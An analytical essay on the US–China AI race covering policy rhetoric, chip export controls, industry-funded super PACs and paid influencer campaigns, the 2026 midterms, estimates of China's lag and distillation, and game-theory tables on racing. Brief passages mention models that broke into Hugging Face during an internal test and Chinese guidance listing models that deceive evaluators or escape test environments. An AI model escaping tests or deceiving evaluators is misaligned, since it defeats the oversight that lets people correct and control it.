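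In July 2025 the administration published the plan, which opens by saying that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". It calls for removing regulatory barriers, approving AI infrastructure faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for government, especially for the Pentagon. The plan came out three days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America who attended the conference, told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests how announcing a race could help cause one, by making it harder for Chinese officials who want to go slowly to argue their case at home.

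Officials have since also used the race to argue against international cooperation. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for such cooperation on a panel with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives criticised him for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote around that time that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard". Yet the Wall Street Journal was reporting that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading them. Trump was still using the race argument that autumn, when he rejected Amodei's plan for a slower pace.

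### What does it mean to win?

Amodei and David Sacks both want the United States to win, but they mean different things by winning, so Amodei wants to keep American chips out of China and Sacks wants to sell them there.

For Amodei, winning means building powerful AI first. He has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it does. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would scale up AI quickly while denying its rivals the necessary chips. The alliance would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and confront them with superior military power if they did not. Selling chips to China would weaken that position by shortening the lead.

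For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He argues that it is better to have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than to give China an incentive to make its own. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has dismissed predictions that AGI is close as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". On that view, China is not about to reach AGI first, and market share becomes the obvious measure of success.

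Both sides of the debate over selling chips to China may be right about the effects. Selling Nvidia processors helps Chinese AI developers now, while refusing to sell them gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market, which should make them stronger in ten years. Which effect matters more depends largely on how soon superintelligence could arrive. Someone who expects it within three years should care most about who has the chips today, but on a thirty-year timeline the strength of China's chipmakers should matter more. The argument that America must win therefore doesn't settle whether to sell chips unless it includes a timeline.

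Each version also suits the people promoting it. Nvidia would sell more chips under Sacks's policy, and Anthropic gains from the controls. Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. A trade group whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed tighter controls.

### The argument against state laws

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Many companies had lobbied against it for various reasons, so it is hard to say how much the warning about China contributed.

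The following year, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow American innovation and give China a chance to surge ahead. OpenAI, which also used the word "patchwork", proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government and said that state rules could hurt American competitiveness and national security. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose the race, but Congress did not enact it.

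The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable, since fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one. But a strict federal law would solve that problem as well as a lenient one. Banning state laws without a federal replacement would leave companies with no specific rules to follow, which requires a separate justification.

The race with China is a reason to oppose safety rules only if the rules would cause a delay long enough to matter. Kelly and the SB 1047 campaigners spoke of China surging ahead or taking the lead, but safety tests take weeks or months, and the companies already run many of them. In 2026 OpenAI voluntarily paused training its flagship model for two weeks, and Anthropic voluntarily postponed pretraining for six. Compulsory rules could cause longer delays, because a company cannot drop a rule that turns out to be useless. To show that the delay would be long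 enough to lose the race, opponents of the rules would need to estimate it.

Chinese developers also have rules to follow. Measures that Beijing adopted in July 2023 require providers of generative AI to file their algorithms with the authorities, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Abiri notes that regulators dropped a proposed licensing requirement from the draft, partly to help the industry. Officials in Beijing seem to have made some allowance for competition while still regulating AI more closely than the US federal government does.

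### Abiri's critique

Abiri calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. He rejects the three assumptions he finds in it: that a lead won by deregulating would last, that regulation slows innovation significantly, and that racing without safeguards makes a country more secure.

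Against the first, he cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He concludes that a country makes a bad trade if it gives up safety rules for a lead of a few months. But a narrow gap also supports the opposing argument, because a small delay can lose a small lead. Someone who accepts the dominance doctrine would add that even a few months could be decisive. The disagreement is about how much a short lead matters, which these figures don't measure.

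His evidence on the second assumption is weaker. He reports that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and argues that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. As he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and engineers may not respond to a safety test for AI as they did to a limit on exhaust fumes. BYD also had years of support from the Chinese state. These examples make it doubtful that regulation always slows an industry, but they don't show that rules for frontier AI would have little effect on its development.

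Abiri is most convincing on security. If AI capabilities spread quickly, as proponents of the race fear, a country that rushes out a dangerous model also gives it to its enemies sooner. He expects deregulation to help foreign propagandists and hackers first, then people who want to make biological weapons, and finally to leave developers racing to deploy AGI they cannot control. He takes this three-stage timeline from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony, where Amodei also argued that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. Amodei could accept these dangers and still want to stay ahead, since he thinks a careful leader can use its lead to guard against them.

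Few people in this debate openly defend the extreme view that Abiri describes. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, came close when he announced a Senate hearing on AI in 2025 and said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation" and avoid "European-style regulations". At the hearing that May, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". A rule that never slows anyone down cannot include a test that a company might fail, so his request is less moderate than it sounds. Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's law school, makes much the same criticism of Chinese leaders, who have called AI a strategic high ground that China must occupy.

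### Do the people who make the argument believe it?

Transformer acknowledges that some advocates of the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns", which is surely right. Many of the people who designed the chip controls had no company to enrich, and Democrats and Republicans with no obvious stake in AI have made similar arguments. Biden insisted in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the development of AI. Others, like Altman in 2017, asked for money while warning about China. Most advocates probably both believe the claim and benefit from it, and people examine convenient beliefs less carefully.

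Transformer has interests of its own, which it discloses. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist, and it has funded RAND and CSET, two research organisations that appear to have influenced Biden's chip policy. It once gave OpenAI a $30 million grant and has close links with Anthropic. Despite these ties, the article names the foundation's grantees among the people who spread the race narrative. The funding's influence may be clearer in the article's sympathy for safety regulation, which the foundation's other work also supports.

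### Leading the Future and the paid influencers

In August 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The group promised to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

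The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), though the main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. The network has a Republican arm called American Mission, a Democratic arm called Think Big, and a nonprofit called Build American AI, which can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors. When the nonprofit launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it as a way to promote the industry's demand for federal rules instead of state ones.

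In May 2026 WIRED reported that Build American AI was paying social media influencers. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian summary of the investigation, describes two phases of the campaign. In the first, lifestyle influencers posted cheerful messages about American innovation. One creator with 1.4 million Instagram followers marked her post as an advertisement but did not say who had paid for it. She later added a line about her partnership with Build American AI. In the second phase, marketing agencies offered $5,000 for each TikTok video that presented China's progress as a threat.

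The suggested script had the influencer say that she had just learned how hard China was trying to overtake the United States in AI, and that if it succeeded, China might get her personal data, her children's data and jobs that should be in America. It ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!", according to the newsletter article *The Influence Machine*, which also reports that the agency wanted women who made family and lifestyle content for left-leaning audiences. In the agency's examples, creators delivered these lines while cooking or looking after children, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Some creators refused because they disliked the emphasis on China or did not want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages.

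The script appeals to worries about privacy and jobs, and doesn't mention AGI or military dominance, the reasons that Aschenbrenner and Amodei give for racing. Yet China does not need the best AI models to collect an American family's data, and American companies can automate jobs as well as Chinese ones can. The scriptwriters apparently thought these fears would move viewers more than the strategic argument.

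OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate ties to Leading the Future or Build American AI and had not given them funding or other support. Palantir also denied funding them. WIRED could not get comments from Andreessen Horowitz or from Perplexity, an AI search company whose leaders the super PAC claimed as supporters. OpenAI's denial may well be accurate, since its president, Brockman, and his wife gave their own money, but voters can still reasonably see him as speaking for the company.

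Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (16 November 2026) identified over 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money for more than a year to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some articles defended selling Nvidia chips to China, and others attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Only three of the articles took a cautious view of AI. The influencers' links passed through a tracking address that Model Republic traced to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups.

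The evidence about the marketing firm is much stronger than the evidence about its clients. One influencer labelled a post as an advertisement and named Build American AI, but most disclosed nothing, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic does not establish that Nvidia paid for any of the posts, and Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, reported the campaigns as allegations. If the findings are correct, influencers took money in the same year both to warn families about Chinese AI and to praise chip sales that would help China build it.

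### The November 2026 midterms

A rival network, Public First, supports stricter safeguards and also has AI industry funding. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Anthropic's gift could still free the nonprofit's other money for elections.

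The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, in which each party chooses its candidates, and more than $21 million went to a single race in New York. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. It spent $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, Stan reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Bores lost despite the higher spending on his side. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and shared much of Bores's position, so the result is poor evidence that voters wanted lighter regulation. The race may still have frightened other legislators, who could see that writing an AI law might bring $8 million in hostile advertising.

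Leading the Future also lost some of its support over the race. Brockman, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a planned second gift of the same size after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not donate again.

Both networks then mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs connected to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million late in the race on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

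| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

NDTV Profit reported a success rate of 85% for Leading the Future and 59% for Public First. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it, and some of its winners disagree with it. Byron Donalds won the election for governor of Florida after the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for him, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

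The election shows less about AI money than some accounts suggest. White's (2026) *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* found that the cryptocurrency and AI industries together had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, spending $74.7 million on losers and $28.3 million on winners. Most of the losing money came from cryptocurrency companies, which spent $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. South Carolina is better evidence of a backlash against AI because data centres were a prominent issue there, but Democrats also did unexpectedly well in states where AI companies had spent little.

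The results are an even weaker test of the China argument. Leading the Future had warned of Chinese superiority when it launched, but the Democrats who won in Texas, Ohio and South Carolina had talked about data centres and the power of technology companies. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Neither fact shows whether those voters want to beat China, since a person can want the United States to lead in AI and still object to a data centre next door.

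Lobbyists can also prevent new laws without winning many elections. A law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so an industry that wants no new law needs only some of these politicians on its side. After the election results came in, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded its opponents of the 60-vote requirement. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million and plans to spend again in 2028. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

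## Is China racing to superintelligence, and would a slower United States fall behind?

Warnings about the race with China combine two claims, that China is trying to build superintelligence and that it would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. Either could be true without the other. A Chinese government with no interest in superintelligence might still acquire it if its companies copied American models a few months late. And a government determined to build it might be unable to go much faster than the American companies its own companies learn from.

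### What does the Chinese government want?

China's central AI policy is the AI Plus Initiative. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that its purpose is to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. When the State Council set out the initiative in August 2025, it called for uptake of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets with models far short of superintelligence.

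The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continues this policy. In its recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party called for carrying out AI Plus in full and seizing the high ground in industrial applications of AI. This language describes a contest over who makes the best use of AI in factories and services. The wording is weak evidence about any secret aims, since no government would announce a crash programme for a decisive weapon in a published economic plan. Chan also testified that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence.

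Some American institutions now say the two countries are following different strategies. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), leading American labs have bet on frontier models that need enormous computing power, while China has used open models to strengthen its industry. In 2024 the commission had urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) also distinguishes American AI, driven by private investment, from Chinese AI, driven by state planning, and says China leads in physical uses of the technology.

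The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says China's strategy is to "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chips, accept that its models lag by a year or two in the meantime, and put AI into robots, drones and factories sooner than the United States does. The blogger infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, because otherwise the lag would alarm them. But a shortage of chips would force China to accept a lag whatever its leaders believe. Chinese officials have also considered the subject more recently, as the analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A national standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape test environments among the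 risks. The framework is non-binding guidance, and listing self-improvement as a danger doesn't suggest that China wants to reach it first.

Beijing's actions on chips are more telling than its written statements because they have required a sacrifice. The United States has approved sales to China of the H200, a powerful but not leading Nvidia chip. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, Beijing has in effect blocked imports of it to make companies use Chinese alternatives. A government that expected superintelligence within three years and wanted to get there first would presumably buy every H200 it could. Protecting local chipmakers makes more sense for a government that expects a decades-long contest, or one that cares more about self-sufficiency than about having the most capable model. Mint also reports that many H200s are sitting in Hong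 Kong, so Beijing could still change course.

Beijing has not gathered the country's scarce computing power into a single project either. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and get the best of the Chinese ones, while DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax compete for the rest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are also missing. It quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge and concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a China locked in a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

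Ó hÉigeartaigh finds that the story of China racing to superintelligence comes mainly from Americans. That would be so even if the story were true, because Americans are the ones trying to persuade Congress. Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously racing "at any rate in public". On the public evidence, Beijing wants to lead in using AI and be self-sufficient in chips, but has not made superintelligence a national goal.

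### The ambitions of Chinese companies

Several Chinese companies aim to build AGI or superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was only a stage on the way to superintelligence. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model available, in early 2027. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long".

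Chinese companies' ambitions are separate from the state's, and the companies have commercial reasons to sound ambitious. Mint notes that the start-ups make no profit and have to keep releasing models to raise money. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Talk of superintelligence helps the Chinese companies attract investors and engineers, much as it helps their American rivals.

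But the distinction is less reassuring than it first appears. In the United States, too, companies are the ones pursuing superintelligence, and OpenAI did not need the government to adopt the goal before spending billions on it. Progress in China depends on whether the companies can get enough chips and money, and the state has much more say over that than Washington does. If officials in Beijing came to share Tang's goals, they could pool the chips. So far they have put the interests of local chipmakers ahead of the companies' access to the best available foreign chips.

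### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates put Chinese models about six or seven months behind American ones. The research group Epoch AI compared the release dates of models of similar ability and found an average gap of about seven months. According to 80,000 Hours, the best Chinese models now score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months ago.

Release dates can understate the American lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to the lead, though that figure is the writer's own estimate.

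New restrictions will probably widen the gap, and Tang's confidence in June now looks premature. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended chip controls to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), operators already providing such services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Zhipu had expected to release its next flagship model in November, but the release could slip into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

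Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could fall nine months behind American ones. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests, the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47, though part of that difference comes from a recent change in the index's method. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, the restrictions will have gained the United States a year or two and led China to build an independent chip industry.

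### What would a slowdown do to China?

In December 2026 ChinaTalk concluded that Chinese companies depend on American ones for part of their speed. It therefore judged mostly wrong the common assumption that if the United States slowed down, China would continue at the same pace and eventually overtake it.

ChinaTalk starts from the measured gap of six or seven months and uses an estimate by IFP to calculate how large the gap would be if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how AI abilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Adding those months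 to the measured gap gives 13 to 14 months, which is how far behind ChinaTalk thinks China would be on its own.

Distillation is one of several ways a company can benefit from being behind. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind. A company that trails by a few months can buy training data and practice environments for a fraction of what the leader paid. It can also copy proven efficiency gains, read about promising techniques and sometimes steal secrets.

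The weakest part of the estimate is the division of credit between American help and Chinese skill. If 16 times the computing power should produce a 13-month lead, distillation could explain why the real lead is only about seven months, but so could Chinese engineers getting more out of each chip. ChinaTalk doubts the second explanation, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and should find more improvements. Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, and denied that the gains came from distillation. Moonshot has an obvious reason to say so, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which accuse it of distillation, have reasons to attribute a rival's success to copying. An American slowdown would slow China less if Chinese engineers deserve more of the credit.

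ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown and reaches a different conclusion about each. The first restricts what companies can use to build models, for example by limiting their computing power or their use of AI to automate AI research. Under these limits, the United States would lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect.

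IFP's numbers can be used for a rough estimate. If 16 times the computing power gives American labs a 13-month lead, each doubling adds about three and a quarter months, since 16 is four doublings. Labs that gave up half their computing power would therefore lose about that much of their lead. If Chinese companies still recovered six and a half months by copying, the remaining lead would be about three months, and if they recovered half of the shortened lead, it would be nearly five. Giving up three quarters would shorten the lead by six and a half months, and copying could then eliminate the rest. By the same estimate, China would fall back a little over a month if it lost all its overseas computing power, which is nearly a quarter of its supply. So the United States looks able to keep a lead under a modest limit but not under a drastic one, at least without Chinese agreement.

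The second kind of slowdown lets development continue but makes companies spend longer testing finished models before releasing them. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real American lead and perhaps widen it. Suppose Chinese companies can match an American model six and a half months after its release. If American companies released every model six months later, Chinese models would stay as close as ever to the public American ones but fall further behind those still inside the labs. China's own computing power limits the effect. ChinaTalk estimates that China could use it to stay within 13 or 14 months of the frontier without any help.

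Longer testing before release therefore sacrifices less, but it also does less for safety. ChinaTalk notes that it isn't really pacing, because the models' abilities keep growing inside the companies. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, and a longer wait before release would not have stopped them. ChinaTalk's result is less comforting for the limits that would address that danger.

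It also matters whether American companies can stop distillation by other means. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers now recover its models' hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences, and resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, Chinese companies can test the code it writes and train on it. If the defences hold, China's lag should grow towards 13 months. The United States would then have more room to slow down, but doing so would no longer slow China too.

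Any estimate based on the past could fail if AI takes over AI research, because the same seven-month gap could then mean a far larger difference in ability.

### How large a lead would be enough?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow by more, he argued, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. He therefore wanted to make the lead "as large as possible" before using any of it to slow down.

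Amodei's condition easily allows Anthropic's six-week delay, which would use up about a fifth of a lead of six or seven months if the whole American industry did the same. It does not allow the extra year or two that he thought could greatly reduce the risk. Even the lead of 13 or 14 months that ChinaTalk thinks the United States would have without drafting would barely cover a year. To get the extra year or two, Amodei needs either a much larger lead or Chinese agreement, which is why his plan ends with an attempt at global coordination. But his condition also assumes that China keeps its speed whatever Americans do. If drafting matters as much as ChinaTalk thinks, a month of American delay shortens the lead by less than a month, and the condition allows a longer slowdown than it seems to.

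Amodei did not say how large a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, asked people in Washington and reports that nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She thinks their policies imply "the larger, the better". Independent tests have shown Chinese models behind American ones throughout the past year, yet people keep describing China as catching up or about to win.

Qian attributes this to what she calls the "but China" bundle, six beliefs about China's advantages that people use to argue against US regulation. Three concern AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data) and three concern its outcomes (sales, the popularity of open models and the spread of AI through the economy). China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.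 China's surveillance data may also help its models less than some people expect. Companies train on largely the same internet, where only about 1.1% of the content is in Chinese, and recent progress has come increasingly from specialised training data, which American companies produce more of.

On talent, Qian cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions. The sample excludes younger researchers who never left China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of the top ones are staying there. Even so, a few hundred more researchers in China probably wouldn't overturn the American advantage in chips during a one-year slowdown.

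She concludes that anxiety about losing is a bigger obstacle to pacing than any measured gap. If no lead ever feels large enough, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against slowing down. Her evidence about Washington comes from conversations on one trip, and wanting a larger lead is reasonable when nobody can measure the present one exactly. But anyone who says the United States must be further ahead before it adopts safety rules should be able to say how much further. Otherwise the condition can never be met, and supporting it amounts to opposing the rules.

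Others read the same gap the opposite way and call a slowdown a gift to China, as in the headline on Leavy's article. David Sacks, in a remark quoted by 80,000 Hours, said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent adds that a lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers already use. Anthropic itself has argued that the democracies' main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. The case is strongest if a slowdown would be hard to reverse, if Huawei's chips improve faster than expected, or if automated research is about to make small leads decisive. Its weakest point is Sacks's assumption that China would not slow down too.

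### Two versions of the same game

The value of a lead also depends on whether the winner can control what it builds. Game theorists use a payoff table to describe each country's choice to race or hold back. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one. As in Grace's games, the numbers are invented, and only their order matters at first.

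In the first table, racing alone is the best outcome for a country, because it gets superintelligence and keeps control of it.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose each country scores the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which a 2025 paper from the research organisation RAND uses in its title to describe the race to AGI. A country in this position should not hold back on its own, and should not trust its rival's promise to hold back unless somebody can enforce it. The people who call a slowdown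 a gift to China are right if these scores are right.

Now suppose that if either country races, there is a 50% chance that people lose control of the superintelligence, an outcome worth 0 to both countries. Every payoff that involves a race then falls by half.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If China races, the United States still does slightly better by racing, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0.5. As in Grace's game with a 50% chance of destruction, each country does best by copying the other, and both prefer joint restraint to any other outcome. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each country would hold back without being forced to, as long as it had good reason to believe that the other would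 too.

The first table becomes the second when the chance of losing control reaches 25%, because racing alone is then worth 4 × 0.75, or 3, the same as joint restraint. That threshold depends on how bad losing control would be. If it meant human extinction and scored −16 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 5%. Two officials who agree that the risk is 10% could therefore support opposite policies if one thinks of losing control as a lost war and the other as human extinction.

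Rendall and colleagues add that a race makes war more likely, because it would speed up the automation of military decisions, leave each side unsure of its strength and raise tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories. Anything that makes racing alone worse than joint restraint creates an assurance game, so the game doesn't depend only on the risk of a rogue superintelligence.

Fear of losing gives countries a reason to race. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which warned that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival. Earlier that year, Wang had said that America must win the AI war. Under the payoffs in the second table, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that China will. If its leaders consider coming second as bad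 as losing control, and score it 0, that threshold rises to one in two.

In this way, believing in a race can start one. In the second table, an American president who puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 40% holds back, while one who puts it at 30% races, even though nothing in China has changed. China may not be racing now, but Rendall and colleagues fear it will feel compelled to if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

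To avoid choosing between racing and holding back, Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States race first and then "cash in" part of its lead to make superintelligence safe and set the terms of an international agreement. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and that the American government would then want to use its lead for safety. They argue that the Trump administration has shown little concern for safety.

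The tables simplify the real choices. Several companies in each country make the decisions, and they can slow down by degrees and respond to what the others do. The Chinese government may not value superintelligence highly enough for either table to fit. In that case it loses little by holding back, and the main danger is that American racing persuades it to change its mind.

### Where the talks stand

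American and Chinese officials met in September 2026 for what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes as the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Trump was publicly rejecting limits on the technology at the time. Days later he and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a regular dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Two days after that report, China's foreign ministry spokesman still called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and wanted the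 United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

Before the next summit, Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and give each government a direct way to alert the other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In September he had also mentioned protocols for AI agents that nobody can control. This kind of information is useful in an assurance game, where each side needs evidence about what the other is doing, but nothing on the agenda would limit how fast either country builds AI.

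Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced its new limits on overseas computing. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition". No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and it is unclear whether the dialogue has held its first regular session.

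Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the words of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Those statements leave room for exchanging warnings but very little for a joint limit on development, the last and most important step of Amodei's plan.

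The dispute over chips could still damage the talks. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American controls. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

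## What do people say in polls?

Donald Trump rejects a slowdown because he expects China to gain from it. Most Americans say in polls that AI is developing too fast, but most also think it is at least somewhat important for the United States to lead the world in AI. In polls from September 2026, support for slower or safer development ranged from 48% to 86%. Much of that range comes from how the questions were worded, above all whether they mentioned a drawback.

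### The polls

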